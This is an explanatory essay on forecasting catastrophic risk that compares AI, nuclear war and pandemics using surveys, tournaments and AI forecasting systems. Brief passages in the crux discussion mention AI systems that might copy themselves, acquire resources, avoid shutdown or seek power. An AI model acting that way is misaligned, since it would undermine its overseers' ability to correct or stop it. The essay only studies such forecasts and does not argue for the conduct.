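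The right rule depends on the reader's purpose. A vaccine maker needs the whole 2.5% for pandemics, because a vaccine works the same way whether or not AI helped design the pathogen. Someone who wants to know how much safer the world would be without dangerous AI needs the 4.5%. A foundation can use both numbers but shouldn't add them, because adding them would count the risk from AI-designed pathogens twice.

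The direct-cause rule also leaves some cases unclear. If an AI took control of nuclear missiles and launched them, many people would call the AI the direct cause. If a president launched them because of false information from an AI, people might name the president, the AI or the weapons. The XPT's nuclear question was broad enough to include both cases, so a forecaster who also included them under AI would have counted the same disaster twice, perhaps without noticing.

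### What LEAP's experts counted as AI

In LEAP's ninth survey, conducted in May and June 2026, experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. AI's estimated share of all catastrophic risk was about 30% in the slow scenario and 67% in the rapid one. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed that speed is dangerous because it leaves less time for governments and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to impose protective rules first.

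The median expert in the survey gave a 25% chance that by 2028 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, rising to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Some who expected this early saw Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerous enough for governments to act. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

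Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two of its models. The order didn't count under the survey's rules because the models had already been released. An expert who took it as a sign that governments respond quickly might still lower their estimate for AI, and perhaps for pandemics.

The experts' reasons for attributing more or less of the risk to AI suggest that they also used different rules for deciding what counts as a cause. Those who attributed a large share to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI rejected this argument and considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Two experts could therefore agree on how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is but disagree about AI's share of the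 risk, because only one of them considers such a pandemic "directly caused by AI".

Comparing the scenarios avoids some of this confusion, because the comparison doesn't depend on which cause the extra deaths are attributed to. With rapid progress, the median chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. For slow progress, dividing the 2% for AI by its 30% share of the total risk suggests a total of about 6.7%. Rapid progress therefore adds roughly 8 percentage points to the total risk, the same amount it adds to the AI estimate. The two scenarios may differ in other ways, so AI may not be responsible for the whole increase.

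The remaining risk from all other causes is about 5% in both scenarios. If rapid progress made wars and pandemics more likely, and the experts had counted those under nuclear weapons or pathogens, this remaining risk should have grown. Either they thought AI would have little effect on these dangers, or they counted most of the extra wars and pandemics as AI catastrophes. The survey results don't show which, and dividing medians gives only a rough figure.

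The AI models' forecasts shift similarly over time. Based on the medians the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2026, AI accounts for a quarter of the risk of catastrophe within 12 months, 43% by 2030 and 71% by 2050.

The remainder in LEAP's figures includes both nuclear war and pandemics. If AI progress is slow, the remainder is more than twice the AI figure, so nuclear war could rank above or below AI. If progress is rapid, at least half of the experts attributed two thirds or more of the risk to AI, so they must have thought it more dangerous than nuclear war and pandemics combined. For nuclear war to equal AI in the rapid scenario under Samotsvety's rule, it would have to account for the whole remainder and about half of the AI catastrophes.

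## Whether a track record can show whose comparison to trust

The XPT's specialists thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and its superforecasters thought the opposite. In most disputes between forecasters, we could wait and see who turns out to be right. That would hardly help here. The tournament's first deadline for a catastrophe is 2030. The AI experts gave a 99.65% chance that AI would not have caused one by then, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%. If none happens, the evidence favours the superforecasters by a factor of only

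0.9999 / 0.9965 ≈ 1.003

Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then be 50.1% confident that the superforecasters are right. A useful track record has to come from other questions, and we need a reason to think skill on those questions carries over.

### Paying people to predict each other

For its long-run questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers. In the version Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022, organisers randomly split skilled forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median. The teams can't confer, so a sensible guess is whatever a careful person would conclude from the evidence. If everyone reasons this way, forecasters do best by looking for the most accurate answer.

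Forecasters who are scored on predicting one another's answers can also do well without thinking about the question. If everyone expected everyone else to write 1%, writing 1% would win. Karger and colleagues hope to prevent this with rules against collusion and lazy guessing. They also cite earlier work in which people's scores for predicting other forecasters were highly correlated with their scores for predicting events, at least in the short run.

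But the method can't detect a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose the true chance of extinction from AI is 4% and both teams believe it is 0.4%. Each predicts 0.4% for the other and gets a perfect score. Someone who knows the true figure and assumes the others do too predicts 4% and scores badly.

Something like this may have happened in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that people who predicted others' views well gave lower estimates of risk from AI and from other threats. But the XPT team cautioned that superforecasters may simply know one another's views. Karger and colleagues also reported in 2025 that people who argued strongly for high AI risk overestimated other people's long-run AI forecasts. That would lower their scores for predicting others' views, whether or not they were right about AI.

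Karger and colleagues also found that these people's forecasts were extreme for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their own view when the result is less likely to embarrass them. That is possible, but someone who expects AI to become dangerous in 2060 has no reason to make extreme forecasts about 2025.

The scores don't settle whether AI or nuclear weapons rank higher either. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088% for extinction from AI, barely above the 0.074% that superforecasters as a whole gave for nuclear weapons. If the top scorers' nuclear figure was also lower than the whole group's, they may still have rated extinction from AI as much more likely. We would need both figures from the same people to find out.

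### Thirty-eight answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* summarises the results, the most striking of which are for AI. This table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
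| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. All four results depend on how fast AI models improve, so anyone who got that wrong was likely to miss every one of them. The table is therefore closer to a single test, which favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

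Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

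However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This adds to the worry that forecasting contests reward people who habitually expect nothing to happen. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, suggests that forecasters with such habits could do well on short-term questions but badly on long-term ones.

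The institute also checked directly whether the more accurate participants had different views on long-run risk, and found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of each risk were close to zero. A relationship could still exist, since 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, but so far the results give no reason to prefer either the high estimates or the low ones.

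### If only the AI forecasts are too low

Forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress since then. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results and finds that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI did so in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

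Suppose AI forecasts are systematically too low, while nuclear and pandemic forecasts err in both directions. Correcting for this would raise only the AI forecasts. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe 1.9 times as likely as an AI catastrophe, so multiplying their AI forecast by more than 1.9 would put AI first. They already put AI first for extinction, and the specialists put it first for both catastrophe and extinction. A correction that large would therefore make the two panels agree on the order of AI and nuclear weapons.

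A correction of that size is plausible. The superforecasters' extinction estimate rose more than fourfold when they assumed that cheap AI replacements for human labour would be available by 2070. The same proportional increase would raise their catastrophe estimate to about 9%.

But the forecasters were wrong about what AI can do, and that is only part of the risk:

*P*(AI catastrophe) = *P*(sufficiently capable AI) × *P*(catastrophe given such AI)

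Test results are mainly evidence about the first factor. Someone who already gives a 90% chance to very capable AI by 2100 can raise that factor by at most a ninth. If such AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, there is more time for something to go wrong, but their estimate still depends mostly on the second factor.

Someone who is good at predicting how AI will develop may not be good at predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe. In his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into AI agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, notes that the essay's technical predictions held up but most of those about politics, geopolitics and culture did not. Whether powerful AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on how governments react, so even this unusually good record has a serious gap.

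We also can't assume that the nuclear forecasts are unbiased. AI test results come out every month, so forecasters who underestimate AI progress soon find out. But a year without a nuclear explosion is consistent with forecasts of both 0.5% and 3%, so people may underestimate nuclear risk just as badly without anyone being able to tell. Correcting only the errors we can see could produce a worse ranking than correcting none.

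### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Researchers can also ask forecasters in advance what evidence would change their minds. Finding this out was one aim of a debate on AI risk that the Forecasting Research Institute organised among 22 people in April and May 2023. The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were domain experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism had suggested these experts.

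The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and arguing. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median estimate | At the start | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Even this small convergence didn't all come from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

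The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant, the answer should on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

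The answer would do so little partly because the sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that they gave it about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For these numbers to be consistent, the absence of a finding should lower the estimate to

(0.1% − 0.01 × 1%) / 0.99 ≈ 0.09%

So the sceptics expected to learn almost nothing, although the finding would have increased their worry tenfold.

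The worried group would also have changed their estimates a lot after a long war between major powers, perhaps because it would speed up investment in AI. Progress in many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes for either group, though people often discuss them. The XPT's AI results are therefore of limited use in the debate, because the sceptics could be wrong about every mathematics test and still see little reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe.

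The groups still disagreed about how quickly AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

Some of this disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began with the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. The worried group also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. Forecasting questions that resolve by 2030 can't easily settle which starting point is better.

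### Finding more informative questions

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a more systematic way to find cruxes. A conditional tree starts with an event that may or may not happen and gives a separate probability of extinction for each case. The tree has to satisfy

*P*(extinction) = *P*(event) × *P*(extinction given the event) + *P*(no event) × *P*(extinction given no event)

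The adversarial collaboration gives an example of a good question. Someone thinks AI has a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a certain reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, their estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by how likely each case is, these average 25%. An event that would change the estimate more but had almost no chance of happening would be less useful.

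McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about what would change their minds on extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. On this scale, 100% would mean that a question tells you as much as learning whether AI does cause extinction. The highest scores were:

- AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual: 6.3%
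- AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement: 3.6%
- revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI: 1.7%
- developers have to disable an AI that tries to gain power: 1.6%
- pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible: 1.4%

None of ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites scored above 0.3%. So even an excellent record on popular AI questions would be very little evidence of whether to trust someone's estimate of extinction.

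The method also took a lot of work, and only eight people scored most of the questions. The most informative event is itself a disaster, so it would show whose forecasts to trust only after the harm was done.

McCaslin and colleagues left other dangers for later research. For nuclear war, the 2024 study of nuclear risk provides something close to a single branch of a tree. An expert who shared its median views would think a deliberate detonation by 2030 was 1% likely, and would raise their estimate of the risk from 5% to 20% if it happened. The most likely outcome, no detonation, would lower that estimate only to about 4.85%, so we would learn almost nothing from it. Near misses are more frequent and could be better indicators, but governments keep many of them secret.

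Pandemics provide more data for a track record. Using a rate of four large pandemics per century, Samotsvety calculated a 33.5% chance of another within ten years. In the XPT, both groups predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030. Checking these forecasts would test how well people predict natural outbreaks, but most of the worry about extinction is about engineered ones.

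For engineered pathogens, the tests of AI models' laboratory skills in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk* are a possible indicator, because experts said the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise fivefold if models achieved certain results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that the experts also estimated how safeguards would change that risk. Test results arrive much faster than epidemics, but they show what AI models can do, and a forecaster still has to judge whether anyone would use the models to start an epidemic.

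To compare track records fairly, researchers would need questions that are about equally informative for all three dangers. They could interview nuclear and biorisk specialists in the same way and publish the three sets of questions together. If the best nuclear question were much less informative than the best AI question, we would at least know that a good nuclear record deserves less weight.

### AI systems as forecasters

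AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, so they build up a track record quickly. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares them with superforecasters. It uses "dataset questions" about series such as share prices, and "market questions" from forecasting sites. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, showed the superforecasters still modestly ahead.

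The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had closed by July 2026. The test could not distinguish the accuracy of the top system, from Cassi AI, from that of the superforecasters. The same was true of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on market questions.

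Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It points out that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024 and mostly worked alone, although they do better in teams that discuss and update their forecasts. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare old human forecasts with new AI ones, which it acknowledges grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment also objects that some systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

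These are fair criticisms, but a contest with up-to-date human forecasts gave nearly the same result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

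### What AIRO adds

The institute's automated forecasts come from its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it launched in September 2026 and updates every week. Four models each search the web, read sources and give a short explanation with their numbers. On 10 September, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

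In its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute calls AI forecasting a promising supplement to asking people. It argues that models can answer many questions without getting tired and can update as the world changes, and that their results on ForecastBench give some reason to believe AI forecasting may now be the best available.

AIRO's figures also suggest a different ranking from the superforecasters'. The models estimated an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, which leaves roughly 2.5% for everything except AI, so nuclear war would rank below AI. In 2022 the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 was more than twice as likely as an AI one. The models' estimates draw on four more years of AI progress, so the rankings may differ more because of information than because of judgement.

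Matching superforecasters on short-run questions doesn't show that the models' ranking is better. The XPT's superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on questions that resolved by 2025, yet the experts thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times as likely as the superforecasters did. An AI system with the same short-run record could therefore give estimates close to either group's, or to neither's. The four models in AIRO differ from one another by a factor of five.

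AI forecasters also seem to share humans' weakness at predicting AI progress. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. He also reports that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. AIRO relies on conditional questions to estimate how AI progress changes the risk. Conditional on faster progress over the following six months, the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

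Alexander describes how the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test conditional forecasts. Researchers can replay the same saved game many times with one thing changed and count how often each outcome follows. They could test forecasts of rare disasters in the same way, by asking forecasters how likely a civilisation is to collapse and then counting collapses over thousands of games. This would show whether a forecaster can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance, which no existing track record does. But someone who ranks dangers correctly in Freeciv might not be able to do the same for AI and nuclear war.
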